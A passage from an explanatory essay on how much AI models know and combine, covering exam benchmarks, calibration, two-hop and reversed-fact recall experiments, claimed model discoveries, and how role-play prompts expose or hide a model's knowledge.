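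| January 2025 | Phan and colleagues | Original exam | OpenAI's o1 | 8.0% |
| January 2026 | Center for AI Safety | Original exam | Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 38.3% |
| October 2026 | Artificial Analysis | HLE-Diamond | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 68% |

On HLE-Diamond, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came second with 64%. The models could not search the web or use other tools. The last row isn't directly comparable with the others, because the smaller set has a different mix of questions and may contain fewer bad ones. On the original exam, the best score in February 2026 was 48.4%, by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, according to Live Science. Newer models have come out since October, so 68% may no longer be the record.

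Even without a proper human baseline, the exam gives some evidence of breadth. Mathematics makes up 41% of the original questions, so a mathematician who answered all of them correctly and left the rest blank would score 41%, less than Deep Think did. A perfect specialist in almost any other subject would score far lower. The best models therefore very likely know more of the exam's answers than any single person does. Testing whether they know more chemistry than a chemist, or more Hebrew than a Hebraist, would require specialists to answer the exam's questions in their own field without having written them.

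### Missing facts and confident errors

On HLE-Diamond, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both got 78% of the reasoning questions right, but only 58% and 50% of the knowledge questions. People often assume the opposite pattern, that a model's strength is what it has memorised and its weakness is reasoning.

One likely cause is that a fact found only once or twice in the training text hardly affects the average loss. A method for solving a kind of problem helps on every problem of that kind, and later reinforcement learning can strengthen it. The choice of questions may also contribute, since the exam's writers looked for facts that models did not know.

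Specialists can usually tell when they have forgotten a fact, whereas models often give wrong answers with great confidence. Phan and colleagues asked each model to state its confidence with each answer. A well-calibrated model gets half of its answers right when it claims to be 50% sure. The measured calibration error, roughly the typical gap between claimed confidence and actual accuracy, ranged from 73 to 89 percentage points.

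These numbers exaggerate the problem because the exam contains only questions that models had already failed. Suppose a model answers 80% of ordinary questions correctly and reports 80% confidence on each, so it is perfectly calibrated. On a test made only of the questions it got wrong, it would still report 80% confidence but score zero. People would also look overconfident if they were tested only on questions they had failed.

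AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's recall test of 3,000 private questions, measures the problem without relying on HLE's filter. It scores both accuracy and how often a model makes things up, on a scale from −100 to +100. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 48 in October, and Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) later reported a new best of 54. If the score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, as its range suggests, a model could score 54 by getting 77% right and 23% wrong, or by getting 60% right and 6% wrong and declining to answer the rest. The difference matters most to people asking about a field they don't know, because they can't spot the wrong answers.

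### Flawed and leaked questions

A filter that keeps only what models get wrong will also keep questions whose official answer is wrong, because a model that answers correctly counts as having failed. Suppose 5% of 70,000 submissions had a wrong official answer and the filter kept them all. They would make up 3,500 of the 13,000 questions that reached the reviewers, more than a quarter. The 5% is invented, and some of the 70,000 were probably repeat attempts at the same question, but the example shows why two rounds of expert review mattered. Graduate-level reviewers may still miss an error in a specialty that only a few people know. Any remaining errors lower the score of a model that gives the true answer, and would do the same to a human specialist.

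Leaked questions, by contrast, inflate scores. MMLU's questions were already online, so a model may have read many of them, with answers, during training. The benchmark was designed to measure how well models extract knowledge from internet text, but its scores don't show whether a model learned medicine or had already seen the medical questions on the test.

HLE required original questions that a quick search could not answer. The organisers then published them, so later models may have trained on them, but kept a private set to check for this. If a model does much better on the published questions than on the private ones, it has probably learned some of the answers. Artificial Analysis now bases 60% of its overall index on tests with private questions or answers, but HLE-Diamond is public. Leaks could account for part of the 68%, but they can't have been thorough, because Claude Opus 5.5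 still missed 42% of the knowledge questions, whose answers are short and easy to memorise.

### Knowledge and work that the tests leave out

HLE's rules exclude open-ended questions and matters of judgement, so it can test only what someone has put into a short, checkable answer. A chemist may recognise from the look of a flask that a reaction is going wrong without ever having described the signs to anyone. Some of this knowledge reaches the training text indirectly, through lab manuals and complaints on forums, but a model can't learn from text what nobody has written down. If Faggin was the only person who knew how to finish the microprocessor, and had not yet written it down, a model trained on every document of the time would have been stuck where Hoff and Mazor were.

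Models score lower on tests of professional work than on exams. FrontierCode 2.0 has 132 tasks from real open-source software projects, graded on whether the project's maintainer would accept the change. Claude Opus 5.5 had the top score on both HLE-Diamond (68%) and FrontierCode 2.0 (46%). *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested models on tasks from eleven domains, including law, finance and chip design, and the best model as of 2 November 2026 scored 12%. By the end of that month, GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the lead, according to *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026). Specialists might also fail many of these tasks, so a low score doesn't prove that a model is worse than they are. But the results do show that how well a model answers exam questions in a field is a poor guide to how well it does the field's work.

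Models also still fail at things that nearly anyone can do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 simple prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to get all four prompts in a related group right. Much of that drop is expected, since a model that is right 97% of the time would get four in a row right only about 89% of the time. Most of the mistakes involved reading images.

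The clearest evidence that models fall short of specialists in open-ended work comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Teams had 16 hours to write a technical report on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths with the model's help. Twenty-seven of the 32 participants said they could not have finished in time without it, and graders estimated that reproducing the reports unaided would take 15 working days. Yet no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The graders found the model very good at literature review and computational analysis, but said it cited papers that were only loosely relevant, overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work, and misjudged which technical details mattered.

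## Whether models combine what they know

A model can learn one fact about blood and another about fish oil without ever combining them. Its exam scores would look the same either way, because most questions test one thing at a time. Combining knowledge means using separately learned facts or skills to reach something that none of them gives alone. The cleanest tests are small and artificial, because researchers can be sure that a model combined two facts only if they know it never read the combination.

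### Questions that take two steps

Answering "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" requires knowing that John Lennon performed the song and that he married Yoko Ono. Researchers call this a two-hop question, and Lennon, whom the question doesn't mention, is the bridge. A model that writes out its reasoning can write "John Lennon" first and then look for his spouse, but a model that has to answer immediately must find the bridge internally, while it computes the first token of the answer.

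That is awkward for a transformer, which computes each token by passing information through a fixed series of layers in one direction. If the network works out "Lennon" in layer 20 but stores the fact about his wife in layer 10, it has the name too late to look up that fact.

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) looked for traces of both steps inside Meta's LLaMA-2 models, using 45,595 questions about real people, songs and places. For example, they gave a model an unfinished sentence about the mother of the singer of "Thriller", replaced the song with "Superstition", and checked whether the model's internal state then represented "Stevie Wonder" more strongly. Across the questions, the correct name became stronger about 70% of the time. They then artificially strengthened that internal signal and checked whether the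 model's answer moved closer to the one it gives when the prompt names Stevie Wonder. It did about 60% of the time.

Both effects appeared together in about 40% of cases, against 25% by chance. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since two unrelated effects that occur 70% and 60% of the time would coincide in 42% of cases. The rate varied widely by question type, and for up to 23% of types both effects appeared in more than 80% of cases. Larger models were better at finding the bridge but no better at using it.

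A model may also answer questions about real people from memory, without taking either step. For example, it may have read a page about Stevie Wonder's mother that also mentions "Superstition".

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, removed that possibility by inventing the facts. They further trained existing models, including Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 693 pairs of these facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay comes from the city of Showing. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included the two-hop question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?") and its answer, with and without written reasoning, so that the models could learn how such questions work. For the other 243 pairs, the models saw only the separate facts in training and were then tested on the two-hop questions.

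The models recalled the single facts very well, and they answered the new two-hop questions well when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. Balesni and colleagues then forced the marriages into the lower layers and the birthplaces into the higher ones, so that the network would use them in the right order. They also rewarded the network for representing the bridge partway through. Neither change worked. Storing the facts in the wrong order could not fully explain the failure anyway, because randomly placed facts would be in the right order about half the time, and the models should then have answered about half the questions correctly.

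The same models could combine two invented facts that had appeared in the same training document or were both in the prompt. They could also combine an invented fact with one they had learned in pre-training. After learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model would often correctly answer who created Kevin's favourite programming language. So the failure doesn't show that models are incapable of silent two-step reasoning. Balesni and colleagues warn that researchers can underestimate this ability when they use artificial experiments and overestimate it when they use real-world questions.

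The invented facts may have come too late in training for the network to learn to combine them. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* by training small models from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a birthday, a university, an employer, a friend and an enemy. The models answered up to 97% of single-fact questions correctly, but almost none that combined two facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend. Models with 124 million and 774 million parameters did equally badly.

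Karmim and colleagues then tried adding nine versions of a text that combined facts about part of the population. The model trained on the best version correctly answered 76% of two-hop questions about those people, including questions it had not practised. Accuracy for everyone else stayed at 1% or 2% with all nine versions. The models had apparently learned the connections of particular people rather than a general method for following connections. Accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at about the same level as before, even for people covered by the added text.

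These are tiny models, and real documents often mention related facts side by side, which may give a large model much of the practice that these models lacked. Results on real questions are in fact less bleak. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested two older open models on questions with up to four steps and counted only those for which the model knew every single fact. From their counts, one can work out how often the model still failed to combine them:

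| Model | Two steps | Three steps | Four steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-J 6B | 56% wrong | 73% wrong | 81% wrong |
| Llama 3 8B | 41% wrong | 59% wrong | 59% wrong |

Llama 3 clearly does better than the invented-people experiments would suggest, but it still fails on about half of all questions for which it knows the necessary facts. When it succeeds, it does not seem to work through the steps in order. Liu and colleagues looked for the first layer at which they could read each name out of the network. On four-step questions, Llama 3's final answer was readable at about layer 4 on average, at the end of the question. The first bridge only became readable between layers 5 and 6, at the name the question starts from. A network that followed the chain would need the bridge first. Liu and colleagues conclude that the network recalls many associated names at once and later selects among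 them.

### Facts that work in one direction

Models can also struggle to recall a single fact when a question reverses the order in which they learned it. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on invented statements of the form "A is B", such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*", and then asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. Each of the 30 facts in a set appeared in 30 different wordings, always with A before B.

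When the question followed the order of the training text, the largest GPT-3 supplied the right name 97% of the time and the right description 50% of the time. In the reverse order, it got essentially none right, and it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the list. Larger models, more data, and showing the model other facts in both orders didn't help.

Berglund and colleagues found a similar pattern for real people. GPT-4 named the parent of a celebrity 79% of the time, but when asked the reverse question about the 1,573 resulting pairs, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Some of these failures may be refusals, since OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about individuals, but base models without such training showed the same gap.

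The likely cause is the training task. Training on a sentence that begins with Uriah Hawthorne raises the probability of "composer" after his name, but it doesn't reward the network for predicting his name after the title of the piece. In *The Reversal Curse* and later work, models had no trouble reversing a statement in the prompt, so they understand what the statement implies. In controlled experiments reported in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), models that had seen facts in both orders answered equally well in both directions, which suggests that the failures come from word order rather than the meaning of the relation.

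Some researchers have changed the training objective so that the network also predicts the earlier part of a sentence from the later part. This fixes the failure on reversed questions, but Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found little sign that the network forms a single representation of the fact that works in both directions. The network's internal representations looked more like two separate entries, one for each direction.

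Language models have usually stored the facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the original article up to that point. It counted a fact as known only if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it, two forwards and two backwards. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without written reasoning they did not know 25% to 33% of them by this standard.

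The strict standard widens the gap between stored and known facts. A fact counts as stored if the model succeeds once in two attempts, but it counts as known only if the model succeeds four times out of four. A model that passed each of the four questions 92% of the time, independently, would know only 72% of its facts. But failures were much more common for obscure facts and for backward questions. The models had no special difficulty with backward questions in multiple-choice form, so they could recognise answers that they couldn't produce.

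This matters for combining knowledge because a useful link between two subjects often runs opposite to the direction in which documents usually present it. Papers about a drug list its effects, but a researcher who starts from a disease needs a list of everything known to have a particular effect, and few documents are organized that way.

### What writing the steps down changes

Most of these failures shrink or disappear when the model can write out intermediate steps before it answers. Once it has written "John Lennon", the question about his wife takes only one step, and the order of the layers no longer matters because the network runs through all its layers again for each token. A model that recalls each single fact 97% of the time should then get about 94% of two-hop questions right, because it has to recall both facts.

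Calderon and colleagues found that letting models reason before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts the models had stored but could not directly recall, with the largest gains on obscure facts and backward questions. A plausible reason is that recognising an answer is easier than producing one. A model that can't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son can still list American film stars and check whether she was the mother of any of them.

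Current assistants routinely write out long reasoning, so users will rarely see a pure two-hop failure. Tests that prevent models from writing out their reasoning mostly show what training leaves behind. Training teaches a model a great many facts but does comparatively little to connect them, so the model has to connect them when someone asks a question. This is easy with a two-hop question because its wording leads to the bridge, the entity that links the two facts. For example, the phrase "the performer of 'Imagine'" identifies what the model has to look up.

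### Inferring a fact that no document states

Training does combine knowledge in one way. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 on statements about the distances between known cities and places with names such as "City 50337". One statement gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km. No statement identified City 50337, and the researchers left out all known cities within 2,000 km of it so that a nearby city could not reveal which it was. They used five hidden cities, with about 5,000 statements for each.

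Afterwards they asked the model which country City 50337 was in and what people commonly eat there. The model could identify the city as Paris and connect this with what it already knew about France, without any written reasoning and without the distances in the prompt. It named the right place more often than in a baseline where it was asked about one of the other cities.

Four other tasks worked similarly. Models trained on the results of single coin flips could say whether the coin was biased, and models trained on pairs of inputs and outputs could write down the function that produced them. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 wherever the researchers tested both. GPT-3.5 did worse when, instead of training it, the researchers put up to 200 of the training statements in its prompt and allowed no written reasoning. But the ability was unreliable. The models failed to learn some functions, and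 smaller models struggled with complicated structures.

This result probably differs from that of Karmim's models, which couldn't join two facts about the same person, because of what lowers the loss. A network that represents City 50337 as Paris predicts thousands of distances better, so training pushes it towards the hidden fact. A network that knows Russ is married to Hay and Hay was born in Showing doesn't predict either sentence better by also working out where Russ's wife was born. On this reading, models learn to draw a conclusion only when it helps them predict the text. Neither group tested this interpretation, but it also fits the earlier example of the bat farmer's disease, where a theory would improve predictions across many case histories.

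Training usually doesn't reward a model for linking two rarely connected subjects, because nearly every document about either subject is just as predictable without the link.

### More combinations than texts

Early on, models looked better at combining skills than at combining facts. *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could write a few sentences on a given topic that show several skills at once. A typical task asked for at most two sentences about sewing that contain a metaphor, a red herring and a modus ponens (an argument of the form "if P then Q; P; therefore Q"). A program picked k skills at random from a list of 101, all with Wikipedia entries, and one topic from a list of 100. GPT-4 graded the answers, with spot checks by people. The researchers themselves took more than seven minutes per task when k was 4.

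Drawing skills at random matters because the number of possible tasks grows very quickly with k. There are N!/(k!(N − k)!) ways to choose k skills out of N. With 101 skills, that gives 5,050 pairs, 166,650 sets of three and about 79 million sets of five, and each set can go with any of 100 topics. No collection of text is large enough to contain examples of them all, so a model that can handle most of them must be doing something other than repeating examples.

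Yu and colleagues turned this into an estimate. After removing the 17 commonest skills, they judged that an average skill appears in at most 1.44% of sentences, that an average topic appears in at most 0.22%, and that a large training collection has at most 50 billion sentences. If skills occur independently of each other, the expected number of sentences that contain one particular set of five skills and one particular topic is at most

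0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × 50,000,000,000 ≈ 0.07.

So at most about 7% of five-skill tasks could have had an example in the training text. GPT-4 earned full marks on 12%. Even if it succeeded on every task it might have seen, at least about 5 of every 12 successes would be on new combinations of skills.

| Skills to combine | Tasks that could have appeared in training text | GPT-4, full marks |
| --- | --- | --- |
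| 4 | no useful limit | 50% or slightly less |
| 5 | at most 7% | 12% |
| 6 | at most 0.1% | 8% |

With four skills, the same calculation gives an expected 4.7 sentences per task, so it can't rule out that the combinations had appeared before. The evidence for five skills is also weak, because the researchers ran only 100 tasks for each k and took the best of three attempts, and another sample could easily have given 8 successes instead of 12. The evidence for six skills is stronger. Only about 0.1 of the 100 tasks might have appeared before, which is far too few to explain eight successes.

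The assumption of independence is doubtful, since writers who use one rhetorical device tend to use others, and Yu and colleagues checked it only for pairs. GPT-4 also graded its own answers, though the five human graders differed from one another more than their average differed from GPT-4's grades. On the same version of the test, GPT-3.5 scored 4% with three skills and 0% with four or more, so the ability appeared quite suddenly between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

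Producing a new combination in this sense is a modest achievement. The person setting the task has already chosen which skills to combine, and almost any grammatical sentence that includes them all succeeds. To make a discovery, someone must pick the right two things out of an enormous number, and the result must be true.

### Patel's question

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Sutskever, raised this problem with a guest who had trained as a scientist. He said that models have memorised nearly everything people have written down, yet had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". He argued that a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see a cure. The economist Tyler Cowen, who quotes the question in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question*, had joked in 2023 that models had made such connections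 but nobody had asked them. He later thought this "less clear", and reported that Patel had received no good answers.

What Patel had in mind has a well-known precedent. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, published *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge*. People with Raynaud's syndrome lose circulation in their fingers and toes, typically in the cold. One group of papers reported that their blood tends to be unusually viscous and its platelets prone to clump. Papers about diet reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous and platelets less prone to clump. Neither group of papers mentioned the other. Swanson combined the findings and suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. In 1989, a small controlled trial found that fish oil delayed attacks in patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease, but not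 in those whose Raynaud's was a complication of another disease.

Swanson's link has the form of a two-hop question, with the state of the blood as the bridge. Every fact needed to answer it was public, but nobody had asked it. A well-read assistant could easily have answered the question of whether something in the diet reduces blood viscosity and might therefore help with Raynaud's.

This gives Cowen's joke some force, but it leaves the problem of judging which links are valuable. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a model has a million concepts, which make about 500 billion pairs, and that one pair in a billion has a valuable link nobody has noticed. That makes 500 links to find. If the model's critic wrongly approves one worthless pair in ten thousand, it will approve 50 million of them, or 100,000 for every real find. So besides holding the knowledge, the model needs a very good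 judge, and the biology graders in the last section found Claude Mythos 5.2 a poor judge of novelty.

In *LLM Daydreaming* (2025), the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that models rarely make new connections largely because nobody pays for the search. Human insight, he says, often comes from idle background thought. A model has none, because it computes only when someone prompts it, and its network is frozen, so it can't learn from what it comes up with. He proposes a loop in which a program keeps drawing pairs of concepts, one model looks for a non-obvious link between them, and another model judges the result. Good ideas go back into the pool as material for further pairs. Nearly all of this effort would be wasted. Going by the human example, Gwern guesses that the waste would multiply costs by less than twenty. He also guesses that few customers would pay that much for an occasional insight.

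Others doubt the premise that a person would do better. They point out that millions of people saw reasonably accurate maps of the world without suggesting that the continents had moved, and that breeders selected animals for thousands of years before Darwin and Wallace applied the idea to nature. These examples do suggest that insight is rare, but they weaken Patel's puzzle less than they might, because none of those people had read everything, and the puzzle is why reading everything seems to add so little.

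A reader commenting on the Dwarkesh Podcast suggested that networks represent more concepts than their internal numbers can keep separate, and that overlapping concepts may be hard to reason about together. This is a guess that nobody seems to have tested on this question. The controlled experiments offer a simpler explanation that doesn't require overlap. In training, a model learns to recall facts from their usual wording and to combine them only when that helps predict the text, so someone has to ask about the other connections.

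### What models have found since

Patel's premise is now dated, and several results have been presented as exceptions to it. Some of the gains came from joining distant facts, some from searching for things already known, and some from long reasoning within one subject.

*Large Language Models Surpass Human Experts in Predicting Neuroscience Results* (Luo et al., 2024) describes a test close to Yudkowsky's example of predicting a paper's results from its methods. The test, BrainBench, presents two versions of a real neuroscience abstract, one with the published experimental result and one that an expert altered so that it still made sense. A model's answer is the version to which it assigns lower perplexity. Language models chose the real version about 81% of the time on average, compared with about 63% for 171 neuroscientists and 50% for guessing. Models did much worse when given only the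 sentence with the result, so they were evidently using the background and methods. The researchers found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts.

This advantage is real, and a predictor that pools thousands of noisy studies should have it. But it consists of knowing how experiments in one science usually turn out. The models did not have to link neuroscience with other fields, and choosing between two results is much easier than proposing the experiment.

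In October 2025, OpenAI employees announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten open problems from the list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of these problems, pointed out that "open" on his site only meant that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found papers that already contained the answers. The search was still useful, because mathematicians who cared about these problems had missed those papers. Swanson also found results under different names in neighbouring literatures, but he then combined them to draw conclusions that neither literature contained. GPT-5 did not take that second step, because the conclusions were already in the papers.

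OpenAI's *Early Science Acceleration Experiments with GPT-5*, from November 2025, collects cases in which researchers inside and outside the company used the model on their own problems. It includes four new results in mathematics, which the human authors checked and call modest. These look mostly like long reasoning with an expert steering. An immunology case comes closer to Patel's idea. A laboratory had an unexplained change in its immune cells, GPT-5 proposed a mechanism from an unpublished chart, and an experiment supported it. The explanation drew on public biochemistry that the laboratory had not connected with its data. This is a single case, chosen by people who wanted to show what the model could do, and the laboratory supplied both the puzzle and the test.

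On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Next Web reported that OpenAI acknowledged results without such a proof could contain errors. For the checked results, a mathematician still has to judge whether the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim and whether the result is new. Producing such proofs mostly takes long reasoning. Some may also combine knowledge by applying a technique from one branch of mathematics to another, but one would have to read them individually to find out.

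In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, which put the credit in doubt. Models that can't join two facts from their training often join them easily when both are in the prompt, so if the decisive facts came from the Copenhagen group, the episode would show little about what Claude could have connected from its own knowledge. Settling where those facts came from would take a record of what the researchers told Claude, and when.

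## What a character inherits from the model that plays it

The scores in the last two sections came mostly from models answering as assistants. If a user asks the same model to speak as a medieval monk, the network still contains its knowledge of chemistry and law, but a convincing monk can't use most of it. How much of that knowledge a character can use depends on how the model works out what the character would say.

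A prompt may name a speaker, a story may introduce one, or post-training may have made the assistant the default. The network then gives each possible next token a probability that suits this speaker. It has no separate step to check what the speaker knows, so the network states a fact when doing so makes the continuation more probable.

The weights from the botanist and lawyer example show how this can bring out a model's knowledge. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model is continuing a reply to a hard chemistry question, and has learned to expect the right answer 80% of the time from chemists and 30% of the time from other people. If nothing reveals who is replying, it might give a weight of 0.2 to the writer being a chemist. Its chance of producing the right answer is then 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 40%. If the text says that a chemist is replying, the chance rises to 80%, although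 the model's knowledge of chemistry is the same in both cases.

The same inference can keep a model's knowledge out of a character's answers. Harry Potter marries Ginny Weasley long after he leaves school. If someone asks an eleven-year-old Harry who his wife is, a good predictor of his reply would assign almost no probability to Ginny's name, even if it had learned the books thoroughly.

### Characters who know too much

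*TimeChara* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models hold such facts back. It used 14 characters from four series of novels, including *Harry Potter* and *The Lord of the Rings*, each fixed at a particular moment in the story. An interviewer asked each character questions. The prompt told the model not to mention anything later than the chosen moment, and warned it that the character probably knew nothing of events they had missed. The main results come from a random sample of 600 of the test's 10,895 questions. GPT-4 Turbo graded the replies, using notes on what the character could know.

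| Model | Future events | Past events the character missed | Past events the character attended | Other facts about the past |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 44.5% | 53% | 63% | 38% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 29% | 33% | 91% | 41.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 46.5% | 75% | 90% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 74% | 90% | 65.5% |

Each percentage is the share of replies that fitted what the character could know. Half of the questions in the last column had a false premise, such as asking Harry, who is in Gryffindor, how he got into Slytherin. The GPT models were very good at recalling what a character had lived through, but even the best failed more than half of the questions about the character's future.

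Telling GPT-4 Turbo to think step by step barely helped. Ahn and colleagues got better results with a more specific step. They had the model first work out where in the books an event takes place and label it past or future, then added a reminder to the prompt if it was in the future. This raised GPT-4o's score on future events from 46% to 94.5%. GPT-4o could evidently tell what Harry didn't know yet, but it often didn't use this unless prompted to check. GPT-3.5 reached only 47.5% with the same help.

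Some of the failures may have come from the model playing along with the interviewer rather than leaking stored knowledge. Half of the questions about future events described the event, with wording like "Tell me your feelings when" followed by a summary.

In *CHARM*, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) tested separately whether models recognise the limits of a character's knowledge and whether they respect them. Six models played 40 real and fictional characters from five cultural regions. In one run, the researchers asked the character whether it knew of something outside its time or world. In another, they asked a factual question about the same thing, with four possible answers and the option of declining. GPT-4o correctly said no 91% of the time but declined only 19% of the factual questions. The figures were 87% and 45% for GPT-5.5, and 94% and 64% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

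To check that the answers came from stored knowledge, Han and colleagues looked at cases where a model had denied knowing a person or character from another world and then picked the true answer about them. They asked the model a matching question while it played that other person. For five of the six models, this confirmed that the model knew the facts in 78% to 100% of cases. But a model that fails to decline doesn't always reveal knowledge its character shouldn't have. GPT-4o picked only 60 true answers of this kind, against 519 for GPT-5.5, so much of what it said out of character was probably wrong. The multiple-choice format may also encourage a model to answer as if it were taking an exam.

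In these two tests, the facts the character shouldn't know came from training, but in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) put them in the prompt. In one scene, a character who speaks no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is in the warehouse, and a companion asks what they said. Each of the 480 scenes had a twin whose secret was a different object in a different place. To cancel out lucky guesses, Zhang subtracted the share of replies that named the twin's secret from the share that named the scene's own.

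Across 11 open-weight models (models whose developers publish the network), the leak was 67 percentage points for speech in a language the character didn't know and 72 points for speech it couldn't hear. Ten of the 11 almost always answered correctly when asked whether the character could understand the speech, yet the leak was just as large in the scenes where they answered correctly. In one reply, the character claimed not to understand a word and then mentioned the parking lot from the conversation. The leak was still 50 points when the companion asked only what to do next, rather than asking for the secret.

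Five of six proprietary models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, leaked at most 9 points while still using nearly everything the character was allowed to know. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leaked 26 points in one condition, but 3 when Zhang let it reason longer. A model can learn to keep a character within its limits, but changes to the prompt can make it fail. Changing only the way the prompt laid out the scene raised leakage from 0 to 62 points in the open-weight Gemma-4-31B. Changing several such details together raised it from 0 to 21 in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

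The leak stopped when Zhang replaced each hidden event with what the character could have observed, such as someone putting something away. That remedy works only for secrets in the prompt. Ahn and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo passages from the novels, all from before the chosen moment. This raised its score on the future questions only from 46.5% to 50%, presumably because it had learned the rest of the story in training. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) reports that telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date also works only partly.

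### Roles that raise or lower the score

Leaks show that characters can have knowledge they should lack. Other experiments test whether playing a role makes a model better or worse at a task.

Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, assigned ChatGPT roles with prompts that began "If you were a". They asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, to describe 196 types of car in 45 words each. They removed the car's name from each description, and an image-recognition program used the descriptions to identify photographs. The program identified about 4% of the cars when ChatGPT wrote as a two-year-old and 54.9% when it wrote as a twenty-year-old. Descriptions written as a car mechanic worked about twice as well as those written as an ornithologist, and ChatGPT described cars better as a man than as a woman.

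In another test, the open model Vicuna-13B played characters of different ages while repeatedly choosing between two options with unknown payouts. Its winnings rose with the character's age up to 20 and showed no significant change between 20 and 60. On MMLU questions, Vicuna scored highest when playing an expert in the exact subject, lower as an expert in a related subject, and lower still as an expert in an unrelated field.

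Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, found a much smaller effect. They gave open models from four families 2,410 MMLU questions under 162 roles, including lawyer, software engineer and mother. No role significantly improved accuracy over using no role, and some reduced it. Expert roles that matched the question's field scored about 0.4 percentage points higher than other roles.

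These results conflict less than they seem to. Salewski and colleagues mainly compared roles with one another, including neutral ones such as "average student", while Zheng and colleagues compared each role with no role at all. A physics expert role can beat an ornithologist or average student role on a physics question and still do no better than the default assistant. The prompts also differed in wording. "If you were a lawyer, which answer would you choose?" asks the model to predict a lawyer's choice, while the model can treat "You are a lawyer" as irrelevant to the exam question that follows.

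Zheng and colleagues also found that choosing the best role for each question with hindsight would raise scores considerably, but their methods for picking it in advance were often no better than chance. The hindsight figure is a poor guide to what roles can do, because with many roles one may be right by luck. If a model had a 5% chance of answering a question correctly under each of the 162 roles, and the roles were independent, at least one would almost certainly get it right. The roles produced very similar answers, which weakens this effect but doesn't remove it.

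The chemistry example suggests why expert roles add little. Suppose post-training has raised the weight on a speaker who answers like a chemist from 0.2 to 0.95. With no role in the prompt, the chance of a right answer is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 77.5%. Telling the model that it is a chemist can then raise that chance by at most 2.5 points, while telling it that it knows no chemistry can lower it by up to 47.5. On this account, post-training has already done most of what an expert role could do, and a novice role undoes it. An expert role also cannot supply facts that the network never learned.

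Expert roles can also make a model less accurate. In Hu, Rostami and Thomason's *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), a model scored 71.6% on MMLU with no role, 68.0% with a one-line expert role and 66.3% with a long description of the expert. Asked for the probability that two dice total at least 3, one model correctly answered 35/36 without a role. As a mathematics expert, it counted nine combinations that total less than 3, when there is only one. Hu and colleagues suggest that the role triggers instruction-following behaviour that interferes with recall. Expert roles did improve tone and format, and a "safety monitor" role raised the model's refusal rate for requests designed to get round its safeguards from 53.2% to 70.9%.

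This doesn't hold everywhere. In *Principled Personas* (2025), expert roles usually helped or made no difference, though irrelevant details such as a name or a colour often lowered scores, even for the largest models. Hu and colleagues also found that models trained on a stronger model's written reasoning did better on reasoning, coding and science with almost any role. The role didn't have to fit the question, so the gain probably came from the longer prompt.

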